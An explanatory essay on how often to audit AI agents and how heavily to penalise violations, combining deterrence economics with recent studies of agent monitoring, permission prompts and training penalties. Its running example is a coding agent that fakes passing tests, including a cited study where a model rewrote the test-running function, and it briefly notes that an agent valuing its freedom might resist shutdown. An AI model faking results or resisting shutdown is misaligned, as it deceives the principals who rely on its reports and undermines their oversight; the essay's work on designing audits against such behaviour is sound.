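# Audits and penalties for AI agents: how often to check, how much to penalise, and what better records can replace

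## Checking only some of what an agent does

An AI agent is an AI system, today usually a language model, with tools that let it take actions such as running code, searching the web, editing files or sending messages. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A run is one complete execution of a task, including every tool call the agent makes. An audit is a costly examination of a run to establish whether the agent broke a rule. A principal who cannot afford to audit every run can audit a fraction of them and penalise any violations found, as a tax office does with tax returns. The fraction needed depends on what the agent gains by breaking the rule, how reliably an audit finds the violation, and how heavy a penalty the principal can impose.

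Auditors sample because agent runs are long. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions by searching the web, collected 1,243 failed runs, which averaged 36.7 tool calls and 73.1 messages. Web pages and other tool output came to about 49,100 tokens per run (tokens are the word fragments in which language models process text), and the agents' own reasoning added another 15,300. At three quarters of a word per token, that is some 48,000 words. If an expert reads 250 words a minute and earns $80 an hour, reading one run in full would take more than three hours and cost around $260. Both rates are assumptions, and a practised reviewer would skip much of the tool output, but even a tenth of that cost is more than many runs are worth. Coding sessions can be far longer. One of the longest in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark in which a user keeps giving a coding agent new instructions,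 took the agent over 1,000 steps.

Economists call this a principal-agent problem with hidden action, in which one party delegates work to another and cannot cheaply see how the other does it. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that systems built from language models fit this description because intermediate steps stay hidden and verification costs money. In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt writes that complete monitoring is rarely possible even with human agents, and that the speed and scale of AI agents make it still more expensive.

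### From action to penalty

A coding agent may be asked to fix a bug and show that the tests pass. It reads files, runs commands, and either repairs the bug or fakes the test result. Language models do learn to fake results in this way. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model in a programming environment where it could write its own version of the function that runs the tests, and the grader then executed that version.

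While the agent works, the software around it keeps a log, a record of each command, its output, and each changed file. After the run, an event called a trigger may start an audit. The simplest trigger is a chance draw that does not depend on what the agent did, and an audit that starts this way is a random audit. An auditor then examines the run. For the coding agent, this could mean restoring the original tests in a clean copy of the project, running them again, and reading the part of the log that concerns the test files. If the audit finds a violation, the agent receives a penalty, which means it loses something it would otherwise have had. In training, it loses reward, the number that the training algorithm pushes the model to increase.

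A failure early in this sequence affects every later step. An auditor cannot find a command that the software never recorded, and nobody can penalise a run that no trigger selected.

### Audits, monitoring and prior approval

An audit checks only some runs, after they finish. Prior approval comes before an action takes effect, so the reviewer can still stop it. Continuous monitoring covers every run or every step, usually with an automatic check that costs much less than an expert's time. Kolt cites the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who wrote that the law punishes bank robbers but does not search everyone who walks into a bank, which would be prior approval.

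Prior approval can prevent harm outright, which an audit cannot, but people stop paying attention to the prompts. Users of Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so that figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do a coding task in which a plainly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary prompt. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier that checks each tool call before execution blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells the product. The testers also had no project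 of their own to protect, so people may take more care on their own machines than 13.6% suggests, though this explains less well why refusals became rarer during a session.

A system can also select actions at random for review before they run. In one experiment in *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026), each turn in which an agent proposed tool calls had a 50% chance of going to a reviewing model, which could approve or replace the calls before they ran. This kind of sampling corrects actions before they happen and needs no penalty.

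Approval also becomes less common as tasks become more complex. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Two likely explanations are that approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and that experienced users, who delegate more, bring the harder tasks. In the same study, Claude classed only 0.8% of actions as irreversible, for example sending an email to a customer, though it had a limited view of what happened downstream. If that share is roughly right, a principal can keep prior approval for a small set of actions and check the others afterwards.

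OpenAI monitors the coding agents it uses internally. The trade publication IT Brief Australia reports that in standard deployments the monitor receives the full conversation, including the model's chain of thought, its tool calls and their output, and that less than 0.1% of traffic goes unmonitored. People see only the interactions that appear problematic. The monitor therefore triggers the audit, which is the human examination of a flagged run. Kolt's reservations about such arrangements are that a monitoring model can fail in the same ways as the agent it monitors, and that monitoring identifies problems without penalising anyone for them.

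### When a violation stops paying

Six quantities describe the choice that the agent and the principal face. The coding agent supplies an example with numbers, all of them illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Audit rate: the probability that the principal audits a given run | unknown so far |
| d | Detection probability: the probability that an audit of a run with a violation finds it | 0.8 |
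| g | Gain: what the agent gets from a violation | 1 reward unit |
| F | Penalty: what the agent loses when an audit finds a violation | at most 10 reward units |
| c | Audit cost: what one audit costs the principal | $20 |
| h | Harm: what one violation costs the principal | $2,000 for an undetected fake |

The penalty cap is the largest penalty the principal can impose, here 10 units. A $20 audit pays for 15 minutes of the $80-an-hour expert's time. Reading a long log in full would take far longer, so it is plausible that audits miss one fake in five.

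Suppose the agent fakes the test result. It gets g for certain, because it keeps the gain even when the auditor catches it. The principal audits the run with probability p, and the audit finds the fake with probability d, so the agent loses F with probability p × d. On average the fake brings g − p × d × F more than honest work. The fake stops paying when

p × d × F ≥ g.

In words: the penalty, multiplied by the probability of an audit and by the probability that the audit succeeds, must be at least as large as the gain. Dividing both sides by d × F gives the lowest audit rate that deters:

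p = g / (d × F) = 1 / (0.8 × 10) = 0.125.

The principal must audit 12.5% of runs, or one in eight. At 12%, the agent would still gain 0.04 units on average from a fake, and at 13% it would lose 0.04. At exactly 12.5%, the agent does equally well by faking or being honest, and by convention it then behaves honestly.

At this rate, an agent that faked would be caught only one time in ten (0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1). The rate still deters faking because being caught loses the agent ten times what it gains by faking. Over 1,000 runs, the principal pays for about 125 audits, or $2,500, while auditing every run would cost $20,000. The condition doesn't include c or h because they don't enter the agent's calculation, but they determine whether deterrence is worth the expense to the principal.

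For simplicity, the condition assumes that the agent responds to average gains and losses, with no particular dislike of risk, and that it has learned the true audit rate or been adapted to it by training. It also assumes that audits never wrongly flag an honest run, and that the principal has commitment, meaning it can fix an audit rate in advance and keep to it even when audits find nothing.

This reasoning comes from the economics of crime, tax and lending. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker described crime as a choice in which the offender weighs the gain against the probability and severity of punishment, so high penalties can replace frequent checks. Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied this calculation to income tax evasion in 1972. Research on lending added costly state verification, which studies when to pay to check a borrower's report, and the theory of inspection games added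 an inspector who also makes choices. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models people who apply for benefits, credit or tax relief. Its example is a United States benefit for applicants with less than $2,000 in countable assets, where the agency can verify only a fraction of the claims. The expected gain from a false claim is the payment minus the audit probability times the penalty, which is the condition above when an audit always finds the truth. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a language model. Its "deterrence margin" is the audit probability times the reward the model loses when caught, minus what it gets from misbehaving. Once the margin reaches zero, the model no longer gains from misbehaving.

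Kolt doubts that penalties work on AI agents as they do on people, because penalties rely on self-interest and AI agents do not by default care about money or freedom. He adds that agents often fail because they lack competence, which no incentive can fix. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" in a narrower sense: a model has an incentive to do something when the training signal makes that behaviour more probable. A penalty in this sense does not require the agent to fear or want anything, because F is subtracted from its reward. That answers Kolt's first doubt for agents in training. It is a weaker answer for an agent already at work with fixed weights (the numbers that training adjusts), because a penalty after one run does not affect the next unless someone feeds the result back into training.

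### Deterring violations and correcting them

A principal can audit to deter violations or to correct them. Deterrence works through the prospect of a penalty, so it also affects runs that nobody examines. Correction affects only the run being examined. The principal throws out the faked result and has the bug repaired or, in training, replaces the reward the fake earned with the reward it deserved.

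Correcting the reward does not deter faking by itself. If an agent loses only its gain when caught, it still benefits on average because some fakes go undetected. With the example's numbers, a fake would be worth 0.9 units on average at an audit rate of 12.5%, and 0.2 units even if the principal audited every run.

Li and colleagues choose separately which runs to audit and what reward a caught fake receives. They used GRPO, a training method that generates a group of answers to each problem and rewards each answer relative to the others in its group. In their programming environment, an answer that passed the basic tests received 3.5 and an ordinary failure received 0.5. Giving a caught fake 0.5 corrects its reward to that of an ordinary failure. If a group contains only fakes and ordinary failures, and every fake is audited, all the rewards are then equal and the model learns nothing from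 the group. Giving each caught fake −2.5 instead moves the model away from faking as strongly as training would have moved it towards faking without audits.

These figures allow a rough check of the deterrence condition. A fake gains 3 units over an ordinary failure, and being caught lowers its reward by 6 units, so with a near-perfect audit, deterrence requires an audit rate of 50%. Li and colleagues' random audits of single answers covered 33% of the passing answers, and fakes rose from about 24% of all answers at the start of training to between 46% and 56% late in training. This fits the condition only loosely, because GRPO's rewards are relative. The condition also assumes that every fake is equally likely to be audited. When audits under the same budget rule instead targeted the groups with the fewest passing answers, faking fell close to zero.

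One audit can both correct a model's reward and deter the model from exploiting its scorer. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models against a low-cost automatic scorer that the models could learn to exploit. When an answer was audited, a better scorer's score replaced the original, which corrected the reward. To deter exploitation, a penalty was then subtracted in proportion to how far the original score had exceeded the better one, beyond a set tolerance.

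The difference matters most when violations are mistakes. If the coding agent reports a passing test because it misread the output, a penalty may do little to prevent the next misreading, while an audit that finds the error in time spares the principal the $2,000. But randomly auditing 12.5% of runs finds only one such error in ten. A principal who worries mainly about incompetence therefore has to audit more runs than one who worries mainly about cheating, or find a better way to choose them.

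## How a penalty cap sets the lowest audit rate that deters

The principal in the coding example has to audit one run in eight because it can take away at most 10 reward units for a fake. If it could take away 100, one run in 80 would be enough. The agent would still lose 1 unit on average for each fake, and over 1,000 runs the principal would pay about $250 for audits instead of $2,500.

Becker (1974) applied this reasoning to criminal law in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of his 1968 article. Suppose offenders care only about the average punishment, which is the severity multiplied by the probability of conviction. If the state halves the probability and doubles the severity, the average stays the same, so people commit as many offences as before, but the police and courts cost less. The state can go on halving and doubling, so on these assumptions the cheapest policy is to convict very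 few offenders and punish them very severely.

The argument depends on how offenders regard risk. A rare, heavy penalty deters people who dislike risk more than its average size suggests, and deters people who like risk less. Becker cited studies of seven serious crimes in the United States in which the probability of conviction usually affected the number of offences more than the severity of punishment did. In his model, this means that offenders like risk, and the state should then stop short of making penalties as rare and heavy as possible. Polinsky and Shavell's survey *law, public enforcement of* (2008) adds that some people who dislike risk will offend anyway, and the danger of a huge fine is itself a loss to them, so the best fine may be well below the largest possible one. Training may also respond differently to rare and frequent penalties, which researchers have tested with penalties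 of equal average size.

### What the cap changes

A penalty cap limits how far the principal can cut audits by raising the penalty. The lowest audit rate that deters is still g / (d × F), with F set at the cap, so halving the cap doubles that rate.

| Penalty cap (reward units) | Lowest audit rate that deters | Audit cost over 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25% | $250 |
| 10 | 12.5% | $2,500 |
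| 5 | 25% | $5,000 |
| 2 | 62.5% | $12,500 |
| 1.25 | 100% | $20,000 |
| 1 | none | |

At a cap of 1 unit, no audit rate deters. Even if the principal audits every run, the audits miss one fake in five, so the average penalty for faking is 0.8 units, less than the 1-unit gain. In general, deterrence is impossible when g exceeds d × F. The principal then needs a larger penalty, a better audit or a way to make the violation less profitable, such as taking back the gain. In this example, a caught agent would then lose 2 units, the gain plus the penalty, and auditing 62.5% of runs would be enough.

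Raising a very low cap can justify more audits. *Optimal Magnitude & Probability of Fines when Courts Dislike Punishment* (2018) makes this point about offenders with no wealth. Fines can take nothing from them, so spending money to catch them deters nobody. As offenders become richer, fines start to deter and detection becomes worth paying for. Further increases in fines replace detection only once fines are already substantial.

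The principal also has to estimate the gain. If a fake is worth 2 units to the agent rather than 1, the required rate at a cap of 10 rises to 25%. If the principal still audits only 12.5% of runs, the agent profits by 1 unit per fake on average.

### When audits flag honest runs

Real audits also raise false alarms. The false-alarm probability, a, is the probability that an audit of an honest run wrongly reports a violation. An honest agent then loses p × a × F per run on average. An agent that fakes gains g and loses p × d × F. Honesty is at least as good as faking when

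p × (d − a) × F ≥ g.

Polinsky and Shavell, crediting the economist Ivan Png, explain that missed violations and false alarms both weaken deterrence. Missed violations lower the expected penalty for breaking the rule, while false alarms raise the expected penalty for following it, so in both cases breaking the rule adds less to the expected penalty.

Suppose audits wrongly flag 5% of honest runs. At a cap of 10, the lowest deterring rate rises from 12.5% to 1 / (0.75 × 10), or about 13.3%. False alarms matter more when the cap is barely high enough to deter. Without false alarms, a cap of 1.3 units deters if the principal audits about 96% of runs. With false alarms, even auditing every run would not deter, because 0.75 × 1.3 is less than 1.

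Honest agents bear part of the cost. At the lowest deterring rate, the average wrongful penalty per honest run is

p × a × F = a × g / (d − a).

The average wrongful penalty doesn't depend on the cap, because F cancels out. In the example, it is 0.05 / 0.75, or about 0.067 units per run. With a cap of 10, an honest agent loses 10 units about once in 150 runs, and with a cap of 100, it loses 100 units about once in 1,500. Choosing smaller penalties and auditing more often therefore doesn't reduce an honest agent's average loss. More accurate audits do reduce it, to about 0.013 units per run if a falls to 1%.

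Polinsky and Shavell note that mistaken convictions also discourage people from useful activities. A model in training might similarly learn to avoid honest work that looks like a violation, such as correcting an error in a test file.

### Why penalties have caps

A fine can't exceed what the offender owns. People who could never pay for the full harm they cause therefore have too little reason to avoid it, which Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem. Polinsky and Shavell argue that the state should use fines until a person's wealth runs out and only then turn to prison, which costs society more. When wealth varies between people, the best fine is generally below the wealth of the richest and may be below that of most people (Polinsky and Shavell, 1991, *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals*).

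Smaller penalties can deter if they apply to the dangerous act rather than only to the harm it causes. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank. Most such tanks won't leak in a given year, so a fine for every substandard tank can be much smaller than a fine for every spill and deter equally well. A principal can likewise penalise an agent for disabling a safety check, whether or not anything goes wrong.

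Penalties for minor violations also have to stay below the maximum so that worse violations can carry larger penalties. Economists call this marginal deterrence, and Polinsky and Shavell trace it to George Stigler's work in 1970. Suppose the coding agent can either fake one test result or switch off testing for the whole project, which gains it another 0.5 units. Both carry the maximum penalty of 10, and audits detect both equally well. On an unusually hard task, a fake is worth 3 units, so an audit rate of 12.5% does not deter it. The agent has no reason to stop at one fake, because switching off all the tests increases its gain but not its penalty.

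The principal can restore that reason by lowering the penalty for a single fake to 6.67 units and keeping 10 for the worse violation. It then has to audit 18.75% of runs instead of 12.5% to deter single fakes. At that rate, committing the worse violation instead adds 0.5 units to the expected penalty, which cancels the extra gain. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the alternative is to make detection more likely for the worse act, as when police put more effort into catching kidnappers who kill their victims.

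Wrongful penalties are another reason to limit severity. The average wrongful penalty does not depend on the cap, but each individual one grows with it, which matters to people who dislike risk. Polinsky and Shavell cite work showing that, for such people, errors of either kind generally lower the best penalty. Severe penalties can also make enforcers reluctant to impose them, and Becker mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict. If doubling the penalty from 10 to 20 units led reviewers to confirm only 40% of fakes instead of 80%, the required audit rate would still be 12.5%.

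### Negative reward in training

Kolt doubts that ordinary penalties can deter AI agents. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". They argue that a legal penalty deters a robot only if someone has built the penalty's cost into the algorithm. Kolt adds that giving agents human-like interests could backfire. An agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest with its principal, and one that valued its freedom might resist shutdown.

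Training meets Lemley and Casey's condition without giving the agent such interests, because it subtracts the penalty from the agent's reward and the agent does not have to reason about audits.

A designer can write any negative number into a reward function, but the training method may limit its effect. Li and colleagues, for example, used GRPO, which in its usual form subtracts the average reward of a group of answers from each reward and then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. In a group of eight answers to one problem, seven might be ordinary failures and one a fake. If the fake escapes detection, it has the highest reward in the group, and the rescaling turns that reward into +2.65, however large it was. If an audit catches the fake and puts its reward below the others, the rescaled reward is −2.65, whether the penalty was 1 unit or 1,000.

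In such a group, being caught lowers the fake's rescaled reward by 5.3, so the method caps the penalty at twice the gain of 2.65. With a detection probability of 0.8, the principal has to audit at least 62.5% of runs to deter faking, and a harsher penalty doesn't reduce that figure. The numbers differ for groups with a different mix of answers, and versions of GRPO that skip the division don't have this limit.

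The reply to Kolt fails for a deployed model with fixed weights, because a penalty can't change them. Raising the audit rate has no effect either, unless the model has information about the rate and has learned to act on it. Audits during training may have made the model less likely to cheat in deployment, but that effect comes from the rate and penalty used in training. After deployment, a penalty deters only if it affects someone who can respond. The developer can retrain the model. The operator (the person or company that runs the agent) can change its instructions, restrict its tools or replace it.

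### Losing permissions or future work

A principal can withdraw an agent's access to tools or stop giving it work. The operator then loses what that future work would have earned, and this loss caps the penalty. Kolt notes that terminating an agent may be costly or impractical for the principal when the agent does important work, so the threat may not always be believable.

*Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) works out how to audit when exclusion is the only penalty. In each round of its model, a planner gives a resource, such as computing time within a non-profit organisation, to the participant who reports the greatest need, so everyone is tempted to exaggerate. The planner can then pay for an audit that reveals the winner's true need. If the winner lied, the planner can't take the resource back but can ignore their reports in every later round.

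The resource is worth at most 1 to anyone in a given round, so a single lie can gain at most 1. A liar loses the value of all its future allocations, V, with probability p. Honesty is therefore at least as good as lying when p × V ≥ 1. This is the deterrence condition with g = 1, d = 1 and F = V.

V shrinks as the end approaches, so the planner has to audit more often. Suppose a participant expects to gain 0.25 per round. With 400 rounds left, it has 100 to lose, and an audit rate of 1% is enough. With 40 rounds left, the rate has to be 10%, and with four left, 100%. After that, even auditing every round doesn't deter lying. The planner accepts that some participants will then lie, win once and be excluded. Each participant can do this only once, so the total damage stays limited however long the process runs.

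Adapting the rate this way saves many audits. At a fixed rate, audits grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Under Dai and colleagues' rule, the upper limit on expected audits grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from 1,000 rounds to a million roughly doubles it.

The planner doesn't know how much each participant has to lose, so it estimates this from how often the participant wins. Participants could distort the estimate by changing their reports, so the mechanism lets them challenge it. If the estimate is too high, the planner audits that participant too rarely, and its rivals have a reason to challenge. The participant itself challenges an estimate that is too low, because it would face too many audits.

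The proof requires participants who plan ahead and value future allocations, and a planner who keeps to the announced rule. A company that sells an AI agent's services fits this description of a participant better than the AI model itself does. Exclusion also fails if the company can return under another name.

### Money paid by the operator

An operator can post a bond, which is a deposit that it forfeits when an audit finds a violation. The bond guarantees that the operator can pay a penalty up to the size of the deposit. If faking a repair saves the operator $100 of work and an audit detects a fake 80% of the time, a $1,000 bond deters faking at an audit rate of 12.5%. A $100 bond wouldn't deter it even if every repair were audited, because the expected penalty would be only $80.

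Insurers can charge for risky behaviour before any harm occurs. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) begins with a contract under which the operator pays a toll for risky actions the agent takes. The insurer prices each action against a safe alternative fixed in advance. Because the operator pays, it has a reason to manipulate the contract, and Chen analyses five ways to do so. One is to split activity across several sessions or related companies so that each part looks less risky. To counter this, the insurer charges for the combined activity of everything under common control. A similar rule could stop an excluded operator from returning through a related company.

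An operator could also insure a reliable model and then run a less reliable one. To prevent this, Chen's contract offers different terms for different models and adds a schedule of minimum penalties, under which naming the true model is always at least as good for the operator as lying. If a false declaration saves the operator $1,000 and the insurer detects one in ten such declarations, the deterrence condition requires a penalty of at least $10,000.

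A contract can reward an operator for using an unreliable model if it counts failed tool calls as safe behaviour and charges nothing for them. When an agent's request is malformed, the software rejects it before the insurer can price the action. In one set of runs that Chen describes, about 36% of the tool calls from the model Kimi-K2.5 were invalid. Suppose the average toll is $5, a successful step earns the operator $2 and a failed one costs it $1. After the toll, the operator loses $3 on a success but only $1 on a failure. A fee of at least $2 per failure removes this advantage. The insurer can't easily observe the operator's earnings or costs, but Chen shows that a fee equal to the average toll, here $5, is always enough if neither is negative. Chen acknowledges that this doesn't make the agent itself safe, because hostile users can still cause failures even when the operator can't manipulate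 the contract.

The European Union's AI Act caps fines on providers of general-purpose AI models, a category that includes large language models, at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, the cap is €300 million. If breaking a rule saved that provider €30 million, regulators would have to detect and impose the maximum fine for at least one in ten such breaches to deter them. These fines apply to the provider's own breaches of the Act, such as failing to supply required documentation, and not to each run in which an agent breaks a principal's rule. For a faked test result that costs a customer $2,000, the operator's contract with that customer is likely to matter more than the Act.

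## How audit costs set the best audit rate

With a penalty cap of 10 units, the principal in the coding example deters fakes by auditing 12.5% of runs, at an average cost of $2.50 per run. This is clearly worthwhile, because without audits the agent would fake every result and each run would cause $2,000 of harm.

If an audit cost $200 instead of $20, the principal would still audit 12.5% of runs, now for $25 per run. A lower rate would not deter the agent, and a higher rate would add cost without deterring it further. The principal would stop auditing only if an audit cost more than $16,000, because deterrence would then cost more than the harm it prevents. So when the principal knows the gain and uses audits only to deter, the cost of an audit affects whether the principal audits, but not how often.

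### When the gain varies between runs

The gain from cheating usually differs from run to run. A coding agent gains little by faking a test result if it could easily have fixed the bug, and much more if it had no other way to earn the reward. The principal often can't tell which kind of run it is looking at.

Suppose the gain follows an exponential distribution with mean m, in which small gains are common and large ones are rare. The probability that the gain exceeds an amount x is then exp(−x / m), where exp(y) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power y. The agent fakes whenever its gain exceeds the expected penalty, p × d × F, so it fakes in a share exp(−p × d × F / m) of runs. The principal's average cost per run is what it spends on audits plus the harm from the remaining fakes:

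c × p + h × exp(−p × d × F / m).

The figures below are an original calculation from the example's illustrative numbers, not a published result. They use a cap of 10 and m = 1, so the average gain is the same as before.

| Audit rate | Share of runs with a fake | Audit cost per run | Harm per run | Total per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 12.5% | 37% | $2.50 | $736 | $738 |
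| 25% | 14% | $5 | $271 | $276 |
| 50% | 1.8% | $10 | $36.60 | $46.60 |
| 83.6% | 0.12% | $16.70 | $2.50 | $19.20 |
| 100% | 0.03% | $20 | $0.70 | $20.70 |

The total is lowest where a little more auditing costs exactly as much as the harm it prevents. Setting the two equal gives

c = h × (d × F / m) × exp(−p × d × F / m),

and solving for p gives the best rate:

p* = (m / (d × F)) × ln(h × d × F / (c × m)),

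where ln is the natural logarithm. If the formula gives a number below 0, the principal shouldn't audit at all, and if it gives a number above 1, the principal should audit every run. In the example, p* = ln(800) / 8, or about 84%. At that rate, auditing one more run in every hundred would cost $0.20 per run and prevent about $0.20 of harm.

The best audit rate is much higher than 12.5%, because a rate that deters faking at the average gain doesn't deter it when the gain is larger. At 12.5%, the expected penalty is 1 unit, which equals the average gain, but gains follow an exponential distribution, so 37% of them are larger. At 84%, the expected penalty is about 6.7 units, and only one run in 800 has a larger gain. Deterring fakes in such rare cases is worthwhile because one fake does as much harm as 100 audits cost.

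Most of the extra expense comes from not knowing which runs are tempting. A principal who could see the gain in each run would set a separate audit rate for each, averaging about 12.5%, and would skip the very few runs with gains above 8 units, which no audit rate can deter. The total cost would be about $3.20 per run instead of $19.20.

The result also depends on how common very large gains are. If gains were spread evenly between 0 and 2 units, the average would still be 1, but auditing 25% of runs would deter every fake, at a cost of $5 per run. A principal therefore needs some idea of the largest gains as well as the average. The formula also counts the full $2,000 of harm for every fake, including those an audit finds. If finding a fake in time prevented all its harm, the best rate would be about 75%, and the total cost would be about $17 per run.

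When gains vary, the cost of an audit only weakly affects how often to audit, because the best rate depends on the logarithm of the cost. Doubling the cost from $20 to $40 lowers the best rate from 84% to 75%. If the auditor read each selected run in full for $260, with the same chance of finding a fake, the best rate would be about 51%, and the principal would accept a fake in about 1.6% of runs.

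### How the best rate changes with the penalty cap

Once the maximum penalty is high enough to deter violations at all, raising it further always lowers the best audit rate if the gain from a violation is known. But if that gain varies, the best audit rate first rises and then falls as the maximum penalty increases.

| Penalty cap (reward units) | Best audit rate | Total cost per run |
|---|---|---|
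| 0.01 | 0 | $2,000 |
| 1 | 100% | $919 |
| 5 | 100% | $56.60 |
| 10 | 84% | $19.20 |
| 25 | 38% | $8.60 |
| 125 | 9% | $2.04 |

When penalties are capped below about 0.0125 units, no audit is worth its cost, because the penalty changes the agent's behaviour in at most a tiny share of runs. From just above that cap up to about 8.1 units, the principal should audit every run. Above 8.1, larger penalties let the principal audit less often. At a cap of 1 unit, no audit rate would deter an agent with the known gain assumed earlier. When gains vary, auditing every run at that cap costs $20 and deters the 55% of fakes that would gain the agent less than 0.8 units, which saves about $1,100.

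The jump from no audits to auditing everything is sudden because a fake does 100 times as much harm as an audit costs. If a fake did only $40 of harm, the change would be gradual. The principal would start auditing at a cap of about 0.6. The audit rate would peak at 74% of runs at a cap of about 1.7, then fall to 35% at a cap of 10. Fines on offenders who own very little follow the same pattern.

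### Why the best audits are random

Economists also arrived at random audits by studying contracts. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered a firm that knows its own profits and an investor who can learn them only if someone pays for an audit. They agree beforehand when an audit will take place and how much the firm will pay. Without an audit, the payment can't depend on what the firm reports, since the firm would always give the report that led to the smallest payment. If audits can't be random, the best contract therefore looks like ordinary debt. The firm pays a fixed amount, and if its profits are too low to do so, it defaults and is audited.

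A firm can be kept honest without auditing every low report. Suppose a firm earns either $100 or $200, and owes $40 after a bad year and $100 after a good one. After a good year, an honest firm keeps $100. If it falsely reports a bad year, it keeps $160 when it isn't audited and nothing when it is. If the firm cares only about average profits, auditing 37.5% of low reports removes the advantage of lying, because a lying firm then keeps $160 only 62.5% of the time, for an average of $100. Townsend proved that auditing every low report is also excessive when the firm dislikes risk, and called this a serious criticism of contracts without random audits. He did not work out what the best random audits look like in general.

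Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, studied a principal, such as a tax collector, who wants to take some of an agent's wealth but doesn't know how much there is. They assumed that people care only about average outcomes. When penalties are limited to what the agent owns, the principal should audit less often as reported wealth rises, and should never audit the highest report. Audits focus on low reports because people gain by understating their wealth.

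An agent also receives a refund if an audit shows that it reported honestly. In Border and Sobel's example, there are three wealth levels, and the principal audits 60% of agents that report the lowest level, 1 unit, and 20% of those that report the middle level, 2 units. An agent with 2 units that reports truthfully pays both in advance and gets them back only if it is audited, so it keeps 0.4 units on average. If it reports 1 unit instead, it pays 1 and keeps the other unless an audit takes everything, so it still keeps 0.4 units on average and gains nothing by lying.

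Without a limit on refunds, the principal could offer ever larger ones and audit ever more rarely, much as Becker's state could rely on ever larger penalties. The principal must also be able to commit to paying the refunds. A principal who could only promise to take everything after an audit would do best to decide whether to audit from the report alone, without randomising.

Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, found that random audits and rewards for honest reports remain best in very general circumstances, for insurance claims as well as taxes. The best audit rate can change over time, however. Ravikumar and Zhang (2012), in *Optimal auditing and insurance in a dynamic model of tax compliance*, studied taxpayers who start with low incomes and may later move permanently to high ones. In their model, the best plan is to begin random audits only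 after a taxpayer has reported a low income for long enough.

### Claims that pay different amounts

Das and colleagues work out how often a principal should audit claims that bring different payments. Their agents are people who claim benefits or credit, not AI systems, and the results come from proofs and simulations rather than observed behaviour. Each person has a true type, such as an asset bracket, and may report a different one. The principal announces in advance how often it will audit each kind of report. Audits always reveal the truth, and anyone caught lying pays a penalty at least as large as the payment for the false claim.

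To hold the value of a false claim (its payment minus the expected penalty) down to some amount u, the principal sets the audit probability at

p = (pay − u) / penalty.

In one simulation, the payments were 1, 2 and 3, and each penalty was the payment plus 1.5. People entitled to only 1 have no reason to lie if every false claim is worth less than 1. Under the formula, the principal must therefore audit slightly more than 1 / 3.5, or about 29%, of claims for 2, and slightly more than 2 / 4.5, or about 44%, of claims for 3. Claims for 1 need no audits because nobody gains by making them falsely. Both here and in Border and Sobel's tax problem, the principal audits the reports that liars would choose, so the audit rate rises with the claim in this simulation but falls with reported wealth in the tax problem.

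A false claim is worth the same to everyone who makes it, but some people are paid more than others for telling the truth. People therefore lie if their honest payment is below the value of the best false claim, and tell the truth if it is above that threshold. Everyone who lies makes the false claim that is worth most.

The threshold makes it practical to search for a good policy. Das and colleagues' algorithm goes through each possible lowest honest type and each false claim that the types below it might make. For each combination, it finds the lowest-cost audit rates that produce this behaviour. It then picks the best policy for the principal. With 100 types, it compares about 10,000 policies. If the principal doesn't know how common each type is, a second algorithm can learn from repeated rounds of claims. The upper limit on its average loss per round, compared with the best fixed policy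 in hindsight, halves when the number of rounds quadruples.

The algorithm scores each policy by its worst equilibrium, meaning the worst outcome for the principal in which nobody could do better by reporting differently. This matters when people do equally well by lying or telling the truth. In one example, two types are equally common, the payments are 1 and 2, and the penalty for a false high claim is 4. If the principal audits exactly 25% of high claims, the low types are indifferent, and if they all lie, the principal's utility is 0.25. If the principal audits slightly more than 25%, they all tell the truth and the principal's utility is close to 1.875. A principal who follows this criterion would therefore audit slightly more than 12.5% of the coding agent's runs, instead of auditing exactly 12.5% and relying on the agent to be honest when it is indifferent.

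### What changes the policy

When one set of simulations raised the cost of an audit from 0.6 to 0.9, the best audit rates did not change, but the principal's utility fell because it paid more for the same audits. The principal in these simulations knows exactly how much each false claim would pay, so the result matches the coding example with a known gain. A larger change in audit cost could lead the principal to stop deterring some lies. Das and colleagues found that when nearly everyone is entitled to the highest payment, the principal does better by letting everyone claim it, because almost every audit would check an honest person.

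In the other set, the researchers held the audit cost at 0.7 and raised the penalties. The best audit rates fell, and both the principal's utility and total welfare rose. By the formula above, raising penalties from the payment plus 1.5 to the payment plus 3 would reduce the required rates from 29% and 44% to 20% and 33%. Das and colleagues also prove that larger penalties and lower audit costs never leave the principal worse off. The proof assumes that audits never accuse an honest person, so it does not cover the wrongful penalties that real audits can cause.

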